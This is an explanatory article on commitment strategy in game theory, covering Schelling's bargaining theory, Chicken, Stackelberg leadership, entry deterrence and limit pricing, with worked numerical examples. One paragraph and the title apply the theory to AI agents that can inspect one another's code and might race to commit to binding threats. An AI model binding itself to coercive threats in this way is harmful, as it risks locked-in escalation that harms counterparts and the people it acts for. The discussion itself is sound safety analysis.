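# First-mover commitment and escalation risk among AI agents

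## What it means to commit first

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a commitment is a step that removes or penalises some of an agent's own later options so that others can predict what it will do. An army commits itself to fight by burning the bridge behind it, and a company commits itself to a deal by signing a supply contract with a heavy penalty for withdrawal. When one agent, the leader, fixes its action first, the follower sees that action and can no longer influence it, so the follower has to choose the best response available. Economists have studied the leader's resulting advantage mostly among firms, particularly established firms that want to keep newcomers out of their market, and strategists have studied it among nuclear powers. AI safety researchers have since taken it up because software agents may be able to bind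 themselves in ways that companies and governments cannot.

Much of the theory goes back to *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) by the American economist Thomas Schelling, who made it a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The essay's central, seemingly paradoxical claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled getting the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding work of game theory, rather than the book itself.

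### Why fewer options can help

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller knows it, and the seller would accept much less. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. But at any such price, at least one of them would have conceded more rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it. The buyer can say that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it.

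In Schelling's example, the buyer then makes a recorded, enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth. The seller can inspect the bet and see that the buyer will refuse any higher price, so the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale. The buyer gets the best price in the range by making some of their own options worse.

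The bet works only by changing what the seller expects. If the seller never hears of it, the buyer has only taken on a risk of losing $5,000. The seller could also look for the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would put the buyer and seller back where they began. Bets with many people would be harder to cancel.

People also commit themselves in other ways. Union officials may stir up their members so much before a wage negotiation that the officials would lose their posts if they accepted a low offer. A government may negotiate while bound by a law that its legislature will not meet in time to change. A principal may send an agent with instructions that the agent cannot change, and show them to the other side.

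The best-known illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver would most like to go straight while the other swerves, followed in order by both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing. Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, compared the "brinkmanship" of East and West to this game. In *On Escalation* (1965), the nuclear war theorist Herman Kahn described a skilful player who arrives drunk and in dark glasses and, once the car is at full speed, throws the steering wheel out of the window (reproduced in the Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?*).

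An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a game of chicken, a driver's best response is uncertain while the other driver might still swerve, but if the other driver has no steering wheel, it is to swerve, since humiliation is better than death. Schelling describes a driver who commits in the same way by going too fast to stop in time. He compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who was last able to prevent an accident, because the committed driver leaves that last chance to the other driver.

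The Globe and Mail reports that Kahn set two conditions for throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. The other driver must be watching and must not be throwing out a wheel at the same moment. Neither condition is easy to guarantee. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a driver who does not know whether the opponent is "sane" or "crazy". If the driver throws out the wheel and the opponent is crazy, they crash, but waiting gives the opponent time to throw out a wheel first.

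### Announcements, threats and promises

If an agent can go back on an announcement without losing anything, the announcement doesn't change anyone's incentives. Schelling contrasts talk with "moves", which involve a visible loss or risk or narrow the mover's later choices, and so provide evidence that talk does not. But a politician who publicly rules out any concession, and whose career would suffer from making one, has made a commitment just by speaking. Whether an agent has committed depends on how much it would lose by retreating and whether the other side can see that.

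A threat or promise is credible if the agent would carry it out, or could not avoid carrying it out, when the time came. Some are credible without any commitment. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, remarks that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had checked the calculations the night before. Going to war with Germany over Poland, by contrast, was a policy decision rather than a reflex. Commitment is mainly useful for statements of this second kind, which a listener might reasonably doubt.

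Schelling also distinguishes plain commitments from threats and warnings. A plain commitment fixes an action, such as the driver going straight whatever happens. A threat fixes a reaction. The agent declares that it will do B if the other side does A, even though B would by then be against its own interest. If B would be in its interest anyway, Schelling prefers the word "warning". A householder who tells a trespasser that the police are on their way is giving a warning, while one who talks of shooting is usually making a threat.

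Schelling argues that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim. Someone in a new car can threaten to ram an old one, and if the other driver believes it, the difference in repair bills doesn't matter, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. This reasoning assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Schelling also considers what happens without that assumption. If the victim might misunderstand or act irrationally, the threatener has to consider how much it would lose if it were obliged to carry out the threat.

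A promise commits an agent to something the other side wants, and it can also be hard to make. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner who would gladly swear silence, but the two may find no way to make the oath binding. Schelling points out that the right to be sued is one of a corporation's legal privileges, because nobody would lend to a corporation without it. Threats and promises often have to be combined, as when the police threaten a fugitive with relentless pursuit and offer immunity for coming forward. Both are conditional commitments, which are binding rules of the form "if you do A, I will do B".

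### Two firms in one market

A small numerical example makes the stakes easier to see. It comes from laboratory experiments by Huck and colleagues, which Hildenbrand (2010), in *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?*, surveys. Two firms sell the same product. The price is 30 minus their total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. If one firm produces *x* and its rival produces *y*, the first firm's profit is

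(30 − *x* − *y* − 6) × *x* = (24 − *x* − *y*) × *x*.

For a given *y*, this is largest when 24 − 2*x* − *y* = 0, so the best response is

*x* = (24 − *y*)/2.

Each extra unit from the rival makes it worthwhile to produce half a unit less.

If the firms choose simultaneously, neither can influence the other, and we would naturally expect each firm's output to be the best response to the other's. Setting *x* = *y* gives each firm an output of 8 and a profit of 64, at a price of 14. This is the Cournot outcome, named after Augustin Cournot. If one firm instead chooses first and the other sees its choice, the leader knows that the follower will answer *x* with (24 − *x*)/2. The leader's profit is then *x*(24 − *x*)/2, which is largest at *x* = 12. The follower produces 6, the price falls to 12, and the leader earns 72 while the follower earns 36. This is the Stackelberg outcome, named after Heinrich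 von Stackelberg.

| Outcome | Outputs | Price | Profits | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint restraint | 6 and 6 | 18 | 72 and 72 | 144 |
| Simultaneous choice (Cournot) | 8 and 8 | 14 | 64 and 64 | 128 |
| Leader and follower (Stackelberg) | 12 and 6 | 12 | 72 and 36 | 108 |
| Both produce 12 | 12 and 12 | 6 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Compared with simultaneous choice, leading raises a firm's profit by 8, to 72, and lowers its rival's by 28, to 36. The leader would also have earned 72 if both firms had restrained their output. Joint restraint is fragile, however, because a firm whose rival produces 6 does best to produce 9, which raises its own profit to 81 and cuts the rival's to 54.

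The lower rows of the table have the structure of Chicken. A firm earns 72 if it produces 12 and its rival gives way, 64 if both moderate their output to 8, 36 if it alone gives way, and nothing if both produce 12, because the price then drops to cost. Customers benefit from that last outcome because they get the product at cost, whereas bystanders get no such benefit from a car crash or a clash between armies. Hildenbrand gives total welfare, counting buyers as well as firms, as 216 under collusion, 256 in the Cournot outcome and 270 in the Stackelberg outcome. The same calculation gives 288 when both firms produce 12.

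The leader's advantage depends on being unable to change its output later. Once the follower has settled on 6, the leader would rather have produced 9 than 12, for a profit of 81. If the leader could still cut back, the follower would have no reason to treat an announced 12 as final, so the announcement alone would achieve nothing and the two would be choosing simultaneously again.

The fine needed to hold a firm to its commitment to produce 12 depends on its rival's output. If the rival produces *y*, the firm gains *y*²/4, before any fine, by switching from 12 to its best response. That gain is 9 if the rival has yielded and produces 6, but 16 if the rival holds out at 8. A fine of 10 would therefore keep the firm at 12 against a rival producing 6, but against a rival producing 8, the firm would pay the fine and cut its own output to 8. A fine above 16 makes that cut unprofitable, and 12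 against 6 is then the only pair of outputs from which neither firm gains by changing its output alone. A fine above 36 would hold the firm at 12 even if the rival also produced 12. If both firms had accepted fines that large, each would keep producing 12 at zero profit.

A firm can also commit to a conditional rule. Suppose it can see its rival's output before choosing its own, and commits in advance to produce 6 if the rival does, and otherwise enough to push the price down to cost. The rival then earns 72 by producing 6 and nothing otherwise, so it produces 6. The rule contains a promise, because the firm would prefer to produce 9 when the rival produces 6. It also contains a threat that would be expensive to carry out. If the rival produced 9, the firm would have to produce 15 and earn nothing, when it could have produced 7.5 and earned 56.25.

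### A race, and where it might end

Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding and everybody knows it. Whoever first says "$16,000, cross my heart" wins the bargain, because the other party can only accept or refuse. Schelling then has the parties bargain by post. An offer binds its author once signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Two letters can cross, one insisting on $16,000 and the other on $19,000, and there is no sale, although both parties wanted one. These are incompatible commitments, which are binding plans that cannot all go ahead without heavy loss. The time a letter spends in the post is a verification delay, the interval between when one agent binds itself and when another can confirm it.

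The story raises two questions. Would agents that can bind themselves rush to do so before the others? If they did, would the result be stable, with one side leading and the other adapting, or would both sides be stuck with threats and demands that neither can withdraw? The answer to the first question isn't obvious because, as Schelling noted, the fear that letters will cross is a reason to hold back.

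People and states are bad at making binding commitments, which has limited the problem among them. Schelling called it remarkable that no simple, universal way of making such commitments exists; most of the available methods are ambiguous or unreliable. AI agents might come closer to the society of "cross my heart". A developer can write an agent's conduct into code, and other agents may be able to inspect that code before they deal with it, much as the seller inspects the buyer's bet. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this could lead such agents to race to commit before they have thought enough about what they are committing to. If outsiders cannot read the program, or its owner can replace it overnight, a rival has little more to rely on than an announcement.

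## How an established firm binds itself against a newcomer

An established firm, or incumbent, can announce that it will flood its market if a newcomer enters. The newcomer has good reason to doubt this threat, since the resulting low prices would hurt the incumbent too. Entry deterrence, which means making entry unprofitable for a newcomer, therefore has to start before the newcomer arrives. The incumbent must make fighting either in its own interest or unavoidable once the newcomer enters. It might build capacity, fix its output in advance, or bind itself to a threat that takes effect only if entry occurs.

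In an example computed for this text, the price is 30 minus total output and each unit costs 6 to make, as in the earlier two-firm market. Running costs such as materials and wages make up 2 of that 6, and the capacity to make the unit makes up the other 4. The incumbent cannot recover the 4 once it has built the capacity, so when it decides whether to make a unit, it compares only the 2 with the revenue the unit would add. The newcomer has not yet built any capacity, so it faces the full 6 per unit plus a fixed setup cost of 16. It stays out if it would only break even.

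Without a newcomer, the incumbent would produce 12 units, charge 18 and earn 144. If a newcomer entered and neither firm had committed itself, each would produce 8 units, the Cournot outcome. The newcomer would earn 48 after its fixed cost, and the incumbent would earn 64, which is 80 less than it would earn without entry.

If the newcomer expects the incumbent to produce *x*, its best response is (24 − *x*)/2, and its profit is

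((24 − *x*)/2)² − 16.

This falls to zero at *x* = 16. The incumbent is safe if the newcomer believes it will face an output of 16 or more.

### Capacity, and whether the firm would use it

Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that existing firms deter entry when they have enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable, even if they leave some of it unused before anyone enters. Capacity works as a deterrent partly because the investment is hard to reverse.

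In the example, Spence's incumbent would build capacity for 16 units but produce only 14 while it was alone, because each further unit would add less to revenue than its running cost of 2. It would charge a price of 16 and earn a profit of 132, keeping the other two units of capacity idle to deter newcomers. Spence pointed out that such a firm has higher costs than its output requires. It also charges more and produces less than a firm that keeps newcomers out with a low price, which here would have to sell all 16 units at 14.

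The weak point is the assumption that the incumbent would run all 16 units after entry. If the newcomer entered and produced 4, its best response to 16, the price would be 10 and the incumbent would earn 128 over its running costs. The incumbent could earn 144 by running only 12 units, which would raise the price to 14. A newcomer that foresaw this would produce more than 4, the incumbent would then want to cut back further, and the two would settle at 10.67 units for the incumbent and 6.67 for the newcomer. The newcomer would earn about 28 after its fixed cost, so it would enter. The incumbent would have spent about 21 on unused capacity that failed to deter entry.

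*The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979; published in a journal in 1980) built this objection into the theory. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* set out the model in three stages. The incumbent chooses its capacity, the newcomer decides whether to enter, and the firms in the market then choose their outputs. The incumbent can add capacity after entry but cannot remove any. Dixit required the outcome to be a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each firm's plan must still be its best course at every later stage, including stages the plan is meant to prevent. This requirement rules out threats that a firm would regret carrying out.

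With the example's costs, an incumbent that built fewer than 8 units of capacity would add more after entry and end up at 8. One that built more than 10.67 would leave the excess idle. Between those limits, it would use all the capacity it had built, and the newcomer would have to adapt. The incumbent therefore does best to build 10.67 units and accept entry, for a profit of about 71. It would earn 72 if it could commit to producing 12 units, as a leader free to fix its output would, but the newcomer would not believe that it would produce that much.

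The incumbent builds more than 8 units because capacity affects its profit both directly, with the rival's behaviour held constant, and through the rival's response. *Game Theory and Industrial Organization* (Bagwell and Wolinsky, 2002) separates these effects in a general two-stage model. Near 10.67 units, adding output at the full cost of 6 would lose the incumbent about 4 per unit if the newcomer did not respond. But the newcomer cuts its output by half a unit for each unit the incumbent adds, which raises the price by 0.5 on everything the incumbent sells. This brings in about 5.33, so the addition would still be profitable if it were credible.

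Capacity can keep a newcomer out when it makes up more of the total cost. Suppose each unit of capacity costs both firms 10 rather than 4, while running costs remain at 2. An incumbent facing no threat of entry would build 9 units and earn 81. Building 10 units is now enough to leave the newcomer no profit, and the incumbent would run all 10 after entry because it has already paid most of their cost. Keeping the newcomer out lowers the incumbent's profit only from 81 to 80.

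The result also depends on the newcomer's fixed cost. If capacity costs 10 a unit, a fixed cost above about 20 would keep the newcomer out even if the incumbent ignored it, which economists call blockaded entry. Below about 7, no credible capacity would be large enough to deter entry, and the incumbent would do better to let the newcomer in and act as leader. The incumbent deliberately deters entry only between those figures, and even then it uses all the capacity it has built, unlike in Spence's model, where some plant sits idle.

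### When idle capacity returns

Dixit's argument against idle capacity depends on the incumbent wanting to produce less once a rival arrives. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985), in *Holding idle capacity to deter entry*, found an exception. Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (1994) explain in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* that idle capacity can be credible if entry raises the incumbent's marginal revenue, which is what the firm gains from selling one more unit minus what it loses from the lower price on all its other units.

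Under some demand curves, entry raises the incumbent's marginal revenue even though it lowers the price. Suppose the price is 100 divided by the square root of total output (again a calculation for this text). An incumbent selling 100 units alone charges 10. An extra unit would lower the price by about 0.05, which reduces revenue on the 100 units by 5, so marginal revenue is 5. If a newcomer adds 25 units, the price falls to 8.94, but the demand curve is flatter there. An extra unit now reduces the incumbent's revenue on its existing sales by only about 3.58, so marginal revenue rises to 5.37. With running costs of 5.20 per unit, the incumbent would use about 92 units of a 100-unit plant while alone and all 100 against this newcomer, which makes its threat to use the idle units credible.

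In this example, a 1% price cut raises sales by the same percentage at every price. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by the same three economists, identifies such demand as a case in which firms' outputs are strategic complements, meaning that when one firm becomes more aggressive, the other does too. Allen and colleagues note that this cannot happen if the demand curve is concave, meaning that it gets steeper as output rises, and that a straight line does not produce it either. The exception that Bulow and colleagues describe therefore holds only for fairly special demand curves.

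Allen and colleagues reach the same result by another route. In their model, the firms choose capacities in turn and then compete on price, with no time to build more. After entry, each firm varies its price unpredictably so that the other cannot reliably undercut it. Whenever the incumbent's price happens to be lower, it uses some of its spare capacity to sell more, which reduces the newcomer's expected profit.

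Robles (2001), in *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity*, keeps linear demand but lets the market grow over two periods. A newcomer may accept losses in the first period to gain a foothold, because the incumbent can then no longer commit ahead of it in the second. To keep the newcomer out, the incumbent may need to build a plant in the first period that is large enough for the bigger market in the second. Robles took the idea from the antitrust case against the aluminium producer Alcoa. The judgment in that case described the company as always ready to meet newcomers with new capacity.

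In each of these cases, the incumbent has some reason to use the spare capacity after entry, or at a later date when using it will matter to the newcomer. Dixit's test rules out only capacity that the incumbent would not want to use, so these cases are consistent with it and do not justify Spence's original assumption.

Uncertainty makes that test harder to pass. *Uncertainty and entry deterrence* (Maskin, 1999) has both firms build capacity before they know how strong demand will be. In its numerical example, the price is 3 minus total output on average, and each unit costs 1 in capacity and 1 to produce. If the smallest plant a newcomer can build is 0.2, an incumbent with a capacity of 0.8 keeps it out when demand is certain, because the price after entry would be 2 and the newcomer would only cover its costs.

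Suppose demand shifts the price up or down by two-thirds with equal probability. The incumbent uses all 0.8 of its capacity when demand is high but only about 0.57 when demand is low, which keeps the price from falling as far. The newcomer's average price rises to about 2.12, and entry becomes profitable. The incumbent must build more capacity to keep the newcomer out, and Maskin shows that some incumbents will accept entry instead. Both firms face the same uncertainty, but it hurts the incumbent more. Because the incumbent sells more, it loses more revenue on its existing sales when the price falls, so it is quicker to cut output.

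The newcomer may also be able to commit itself. *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* adds fixed costs that a firm can avoid by shutting down. A newcomer can then build a plant so large that the investment makes sense only if it expects the incumbent to leave, and the incumbent infers this and leaves. To prevent this, the incumbent typically has to start with less capacity, not more. A large plant commits its owner to low running costs but not to staying in the market.

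### Output fixed in advance

Suppose the incumbent can commit to an output, not just a capacity. It commits to producing 16 units whatever happens, and the newcomer can see this. The newcomer would earn nothing even with its best reply, so it stays out. The incumbent sells the 16 units at 14 each and earns 128, compared with 71 if it could commit only to capacity.

Dixit examined this case in *A Model Of Duopoly Suggesting A Theory Of Entry Barriers*. In the paper's basic version, the incumbent keeps its quantity unchanged after entry. The incumbent is in the same position as the leader in the Stackelberg game, except that the follower can now stay out of the market. Holt and Scheffman (1988), in *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, give a smaller example in which the newcomer can bring only one unit to market. If both firms produce one unit, each earns 2. If the incumbent commits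 to two units, the newcomer can't make a profit and the incumbent earns 4. The model doesn't include an action that commits the incumbent to this output. Holt and Scheffman add that the incumbent would have to find one and then convey the commitment to the newcomer.

An incumbent could bind itself with a penalty, like the fines in the earlier two-firm market. In the main example, an incumbent with 16 units of capacity would gain about 28 by cutting its output to 10.67 when a newcomer produces 6.67. An enforceable contract to forfeit 30 if it ever produced less than 16 would therefore keep its output at 16.

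Contracts with customers can also deter entry. *Entry Deterrence and Predation* describes a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which a buyer wants one unit and values it at 1. The incumbent can make it for ½, while a newcomer's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a contract, the newcomer enters whenever its cost is below ½. If the incumbent offers a contract at a price of ¾, with a penalty of ½ if the buyer goes elsewhere, a newcomer has to charge ¼ or less to win the buyer. The probability of entry therefore drops from one half to one quarter.

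The buyer loses nothing on average by signing, and the incumbent gains. Some of that gain comes from the newcomer, because any newcomer that enters must price low enough to offset the buyer's penalty. The contract also keeps out newcomers with costs between ¼ and ½, even though they could make the product more cheaply than the incumbent.

Fixing output at 16 lowers the incumbent's profit even when it keeps the newcomer out. Alone in the market, the incumbent would earn 144 by producing 12, but only 128 by producing 16. If it kept the freedom to cut back when the newcomer stayed away, it would need another way to convince the newcomer that it would not cut back after entry.

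### A threat that applies only if entry occurs

A conditional commitment provides that assurance. The incumbent binds itself to produce 24 units if a newcomer enters, and is otherwise free to choose its output. At 24 units the price is already down to 6 before the newcomer sells anything, so the newcomer would lose money on every unit it sold, in addition to paying the fixed cost. It therefore stays out, and the incumbent produces 12 units and earns the full monopoly profit of 144 without having to carry out the threat.

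| What the incumbent can bind | Newcomer enters? | Incumbent's output | Price | Incumbent's profit | Newcomer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 8 | 14 | 64 | 48 |
| Capacity only | Yes | 10.67 | 12.67 | 71 | 28 |
| Output of 16 | No | 16 | 14 | 128 | 0 |
| Output of 24 if entry occurs | No | 12 | 18 | 144 | 0 |

*Computed for this text. The incumbent has no fixed cost left to pay; profits are rounded.*

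The more firmly the incumbent can bind itself, the more it gains from moving first. Compared with having no means of commitment, it gains 7 if it can bind only its capacity, 64 if it can bind its output, and 80 if it can bind itself to the threat. A firm might hurry much more for a gain of 80 than for a gain of 7. A newcomer still earns 28 when facing a capacity commitment, but nothing when facing either of the stronger ones. Under the strongest commitment, buyers pay the monopoly price.

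A binding threat to produce 16 units after entry would keep this newcomer out, just as a threat to produce 24 would, but would cost the incumbent much less if carried out by mistake. Suppose the incumbent has built its usual 12 units of capacity, and a newcomer enters anyway and produces 4. The incumbent could earn 96 by staying at 12. Producing 16 would leave it with 64, and producing 24 would drive the price down to 2 and cause a loss of 96.

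The harsher threat works against a newcomer with any fixed cost, however small, while the milder one works only if the fixed cost is at least 16. An incumbent that does not know its rival's fixed cost therefore has a reason to choose the harsher threat, even though it would do more damage if it failed. It could fail if the newcomer never learned of it or had already bound itself to enter regardless.

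The incumbent must also be physically able to carry out the threat, which here means doubling its capacity before the newcomer has established itself. If building takes too long, it needs the spare capacity from the start, much like Spence's idle plant. With 16 units of capacity and a forfeit of 30 that applies only after entry, the incumbent could run 14 units while alone and earn 132. These are Spence's figures, but here a contract makes the threat credible.

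The extension of Dixit's duopoly model covers a threat to raise output after entry, backed by excess capacity the firm already holds. Spulber's *Capacity, Output and Sequential Entry* (1981) compares holding output constant at the deterring level with holding spare capacity and raising output only once entry threatens. The second strategy lets the firm profit from its monopoly in the meantime, but the newcomer has to believe in an increase it has not yet seen.

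Ordinary firms would struggle to make the pure threat binding. Once the newcomer is in the market, both firms would gain from cancelling the contract, and they could pay its holder to agree, as with the bet in Schelling's house sale. An incumbent could earn the 144 if the contract could not be cancelled this way.

### Why a low price is different

Before Spence, economists explained entry deterrence with a simpler theory, limit pricing, which Allen and colleagues trace to Joe Bain, Paolo Sylos-Labini and Franco Modigliani. In this theory, the incumbent deters newcomers by charging less than a monopolist would. The theory assumes that newcomers expect established firms to maintain their output after entry, which is known as the Sylos postulate. In the main example, the limit price would be 14, at which the incumbent sells 16 units and appears to leave no room for anyone else.

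An incumbent that charges 14 sells 16 units, as it would if it had bound its output at 16, but it can still change its price on the day the newcomer arrives. As Bagwell and Wolinsky explain, if demand and costs after entry don't depend on the earlier price, neither does the profit that a newcomer can expect. In the example, the incumbent would cut its output to 10.67 after entry whether it had previously sold 16 units at 14 or 12 units at 18. The newcomer would earn about 28 in either case, so the low price would have cost the incumbent 16 in profit without deterring entry.

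Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, gave a different reason why a low price might affect a newcomer's decision to enter. In their model, the incumbent knows something the newcomer does not, such as the incumbent's costs. The newcomer wants to avoid competing with a low-cost firm, and a low price may be evidence that the incumbent is one.

The evidence is useful only if a high-cost incumbent would not charge the same price. Another example, computed for this text, shows how this can happen. The price is again 30 minus total output, but capacity plays no part. The incumbent's unit cost is either 6 or 3, and the newcomer doesn't know which. The newcomer has a unit cost of 6 and a fixed cost of 50. The incumbent has the market to itself for one period, after which the newcomer sees its price and decides whether to enter for a second. In the second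 period costs become known, and if the newcomer has entered, the two firms choose their outputs simultaneously. Before its fixed cost, the newcomer would earn 64 against a high-cost incumbent and 49 against a low-cost one, so entry is profitable only if the incumbent's cost is high.

Suppose the low-cost incumbent charges 9 in the first period. A high-cost incumbent that copied this price would earn 63 in that period instead of the 144 it could earn at its best price of 18. Keeping the newcomer out would then earn it 144 instead of 64 in the second period. It would give up 81 to gain 80, so it doesn't copy. The low-cost incumbent gives up only about 56, because it makes more on each unit it sells at 9, and it protects about 82 of later profit. The newcomer can therefore take a price of 9 as a sign of low costs and stay away.

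In this case the newcomer enters exactly when it would have if it had known the incumbent's costs all along. The incumbent has charged a low price only to reveal its costs, and customers have benefited. Milgrom and Roberts showed that limit pricing can also make entry less or more likely than it would be with full information.

Entry would be less likely here if the newcomer already thought the chance that the incumbent had low costs was greater than 14 in 15. A high-cost incumbent could then charge 16.50, the price a low-cost monopolist would choose if it did not need to signal its costs. The newcomer would learn nothing from the price and would stay out, although entry would have been profitable.

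Limit pricing in this form conveys information but does not commit the incumbent, whose later options all remain open and become no more expensive. A low price would not affect the decision of a newcomer that already knew the incumbent's costs, but a binding output or threat would still keep it out. Brighi and D'Amato (2022), in *Limit pricing and strategic investment*, describe signaling and commitment as important but separate pillars of research on competition between firms. An investment can do both, since a new plant may reveal something about the builder's costs while also changing what the builder will want to do next.

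## When moving first helps and when it hurts

In the markets described so far, a firm that committed itself to a large output gained because its rival responded by producing less. But if a petrol station commits itself to low prices, the station across the road will probably cut its prices too, and both may earn less than if neither had cut prices.

*Multimarket Oligopoly* introduced the standard names for the two cases. Actions are strategic complements, described earlier, when aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive, and strategic substitutes when it makes the other back down. The responses differ because the first firm's aggression raises the rival's gain from being slightly more aggressive when actions are complements and lowers that gain when they are substitutes.

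The slope of a firm's best response shows which case applies. In the earlier quantity market, the best response slopes down because a firm's best output falls as its rival's output rises, so outputs are substitutes. When firms choose prices, the best response slopes up because a price cut by one firm usually makes it worthwhile for the other to cut too, so prices are complements. If a firm's profit π depends on its own action *a* and its rival's action *b*, the slope has the same sign as ∂²π/∂*a*∂*b*.

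In an MIT lecture on strategic investment, Ellison warns that prices are not always complements. When a rival raises its price, a firm gains customers, which is a reason to charge more. But if the increase also makes the firm's customers more sensitive to price, the firm may do better by charging less.

### A market where both would rather follow

Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products and compete on price. In this example, computed for this text, a firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 16 − 2*p* + *r* units and has no costs. Its profit is

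*p* × (16 − 2*p* + *r*),

which is largest when *p* = 4 + *r*/4. If the firms choose simultaneously, each charges 5.33 and earns 56.9.

The leader knows the follower will match a quarter of any price rise. Given the follower's best response, the leader's profit is *p* × (20 − 1.75*p*), which is largest at a price of 5.71. The follower then charges slightly less, 5.43. The leader earns 57.1 and the follower 58.9.

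| Profit per firm | Quantity market | Price market |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose simultaneously | 64 | 56.9 |
| Leader | 72 | 57.1 |
| Follower | 36 | 58.9 |
| Both take the leader's action | 0 | 58.8 |

*Computed for this text. The quantity market is the earlier one, with a price of 30 minus total output and a unit cost of 6.*

In the price market, both firms prefer setting prices in turn to setting them simultaneously, and each would rather follow. The leader helps its rival by keeping its price high, and gains only about 0.25. A leader that aggressively committed to a price of 4 would do worse. The follower would charge 5, leaving the leader with 52 and the follower with 50.

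*Second Mover Advantage and Bertrand Dynamic Competition* (O'Higgins, Palomba and Sbriglia, 2010) summarises the general pattern Esther Gal-Or established in 1985: the follower has the advantage when best responses slope up, and the leader has it when they slope down.

Neither firm in the price market has much reason to hurry. By waiting, a firm gives up at most the 0.25 it could have gained by leading, and it gains about 2 if the other firm goes first. In *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (Fonseca, 2019), participants chose when to set their prices, and both sides waited in 61% of the random pairings. If both firms rushed to lead, they would also do each other little harm, since each would charge 5.71 and earn 58.8. In the quantity market, both firms lose all their profits if they both try to lead.

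Customers are worse off under sequential pricing here, because both firms charge more than they would if they set prices simultaneously. The price increase can be much larger in other models. *Sequential Price Setting* (Heggedal, Helland and Moen, 2023) studies a market where moving from simultaneous to sequential pricing raises prices to the monopoly level in the only symmetric equilibrium, although an asymmetric equilibrium has lower average prices.

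### Price leadership in the laboratory

In *Simultaneous and sequential price competition in heterogeneous duopoly markets*, Kübler and Müller (2001) tested price leadership using the same demand formula. According to Hildenbrand, 120 students took part in ten sessions of 15 rounds at Humboldt University in Berlin. In the main sequential treatment, the experimenters randomly re-paired participants and asked each follower to state a reply to every price the leader might choose. Other treatments kept the pairs together or let followers respond only to the price they saw.

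Leaders charged more on average than firms that chose simultaneously, as the theory predicts. Followers did not, although the theory predicts slightly higher prices for them too. Followers earned more than they would have under simultaneous choice, while leaders gained nothing from moving first and earned significantly less than followers.

Hildenbrand's reading is more favorable to the theory, since median prices over the last five rounds matched the predictions when the pairs were random. The survey lists predicted profits of 53 for simultaneous choice, 58 for a leader and 68 for a follower. These differ from the exact solution of the demand formula but rank the three positions in the same order. Either way, the experiment gives good support for the follower's advantage and little for the idea that leading beats simultaneous choice. In the exact solution, leading raises profit by less than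 half a percent over simultaneous choice, so even small departures from best responses could remove the gain.

The theory did less well in the quantity market. Hildenbrand describes experiments by Huck and colleagues in which 134 students played either the simultaneous or the leader-and-follower version. When pairs changed at random, leaders mostly produced less than the predicted 12 units and followers typically produced more than 6. Followers may dislike earning less than the leader and give up some profit to narrow the gap. Another possible explanation is that mistakes near the best response cost little. A follower facing 12 units earns 36 by producing 6 and 35 by producing 7, but the extra unit costs the leader 12. In the price market, moving in sequence should make both sides better off, so followers have less reason for resentment.

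The follower's advantage also depends on what the follower knows. In *Reciprocity and Learning Effects in Price Competition*, Nese, O'Higgins and Sbriglia (2023) ran a sequential price game with 80 participants trained in economics. When participants could see only the profits in their own market, prices fell well below the predicted level and the follower's advantage disappeared. When they could see prices in every market, strategic advantages and collusion appeared in almost all markets.

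First movers may also be at a disadvantage because they have to guess what kind of person will respond. *Competing for market shares* (Hoertnagl et al., 2019) found that second movers earned more even in a contest where neither position has an advantage in theory. First movers seemed to respond to the uncertainty by acting more cooperatively, and second movers exploited this by investing more.

### Investments that make a firm tough or soft

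Firms usually commit by building a plant, advertising or adopting a new technology, and seldom by committing directly to a price. Such investments change how they will want to compete later. In 1984, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole classified these investments by their effect on the rival. As Ellison explains it, an investment makes a firm tough if it lowers the profit the rival can expect once both firms have adjusted, and soft if it raises that profit.

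Cutting production costs makes a firm tough, because it will then charge less or produce more. Advertising that makes people want the product from any seller makes the firm soft. Some investments are hard to classify as tough or soft. A campaign that wins a firm loyal customers takes them away from the rival, but it also tempts the firm to charge those customers more, which helps the rival.

If the firm wants to keep the rival out, it should make entry less profitable by investing more in whatever makes it a tough competitor, or less in whatever makes it a soft one. If the rival will be in the market anyway, the slope of the best response also matters.

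| The investment makes the firm | To keep the rival out | If the rival stays and actions are substitutes | If the rival stays and actions are complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | Invest more | Invest more | Invest less |
| Soft | Invest less | Invest less | Invest more |

When the firm wants to keep a rival out, "more" and "less" are relative to what it would invest if no newcomer threatened. When the rival stays, they are relative to what the firm would invest if the rival could not see the investment. The last two columns apply to investments that affect the rival only through the firm's later behaviour, such as an investment that cuts the firm's costs.

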